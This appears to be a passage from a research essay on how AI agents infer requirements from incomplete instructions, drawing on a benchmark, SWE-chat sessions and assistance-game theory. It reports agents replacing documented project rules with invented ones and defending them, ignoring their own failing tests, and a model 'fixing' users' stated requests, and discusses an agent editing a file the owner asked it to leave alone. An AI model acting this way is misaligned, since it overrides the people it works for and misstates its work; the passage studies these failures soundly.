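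When the owner reported a problem, the eight models met the underlying requirement by the next attempt in only 45% of cases, and by the one after that in another 15%. The owner describes a symptom, and the agent has to find the rule behind it. In one task, the owner reports that a connection stayed open after a response ended. The requirement is to close the connection exactly once, whether the response finishes, fails or is abandoned. An agent that repairs only the reported case fails again. It has to generalize, as the Minecraft assistant did when it saw the player break one extra block and removed the rest.

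The researchers also required three models to investigate and write a plan before editing anything. None completed more tasks this way, and two completed fewer. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

An audit of 100 failed runs found that in 10, the agent carried out the owner's mistaken idea despite contrary records, which is the failure the title refers to. In 25, the agent replaced a documented project rule with one it had made up, then defended its own rule over several attempts. In another 21, the agent's own test showed the violation, but the agent changed nothing. Most of these agents apparently looked beyond the instruction but handled the evidence badly. Under Christiano's definition, most of the failures would count as failures of competence.

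Liu and colleagues examined 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* to see how often real instructions are incomplete. In 56, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions. This count includes inferences from errors and results that appeared during the work, so the share an agent could have inferred at the start must be lower.

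### When the user's words should win

A system that treats words as evidence can decide that the user didn't mean them. Suppose 99% of people want a 3-minute toast, 1% want a 30-minute one, and a user types "30 minutes". If one in a hundred of the people who want 3 minutes types an extra zero by mistake, the two readings are about equally likely, and the system may well ignore a length the user stated clearly. If only one in a thousand does, the chance that the user meant 30 minutes is about 91%. Overestimating how often people make mistakes therefore does the most harm to people with unusual wishes. The language model in *Maestro* made this kind of error when it "fixed" fantastical requests because they were illogical.

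An agent can also be right about what a user wants and still lack permission to do it. In one TiGanEval task, the owner asks the agent to leave a file alone because every region uses the same copy. The agent might correctly infer that the owner would be happier with a different version, but it should suggest the change rather than make it. It seems sensible for an agent to use evidence to fill gaps in an instruction, but to check with the user before letting that evidence override explicit words.

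The idea of a true goal behind the words is also a problem. Inverse reward design assumes that the designer has one, and assistance games assume that the person knows $\theta$ from the start and that it never changes. A designer whose intent is still indeterminate has no $\theta$ to reveal. A system that guessed one and acted on it could also influence what the user settles on, since a user with no firm preference may accept the first good draft. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's repeated updates suit this user better in practice, although their proof also assumes fixed preferences. TiGanEval avoids the problem by fixing its requirements in advance. That makes sense for double charges, but whether a recurring fault gets a new log entry seems closer to a convention, which an owner might want to change.

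Single-shot generation is limited mainly by missing information. In the example with Taylor, the best possible interpretation of the prompt is right 57% of the time. Better inference can estimate that uncertainty more accurately, but it can't determine which party Taylor is having. An agent with access to the user's calendar might find out without asking, much as the agents in TiGanEval could discover the double charges in the payment records, but an image model that receives one sentence has no records to search.
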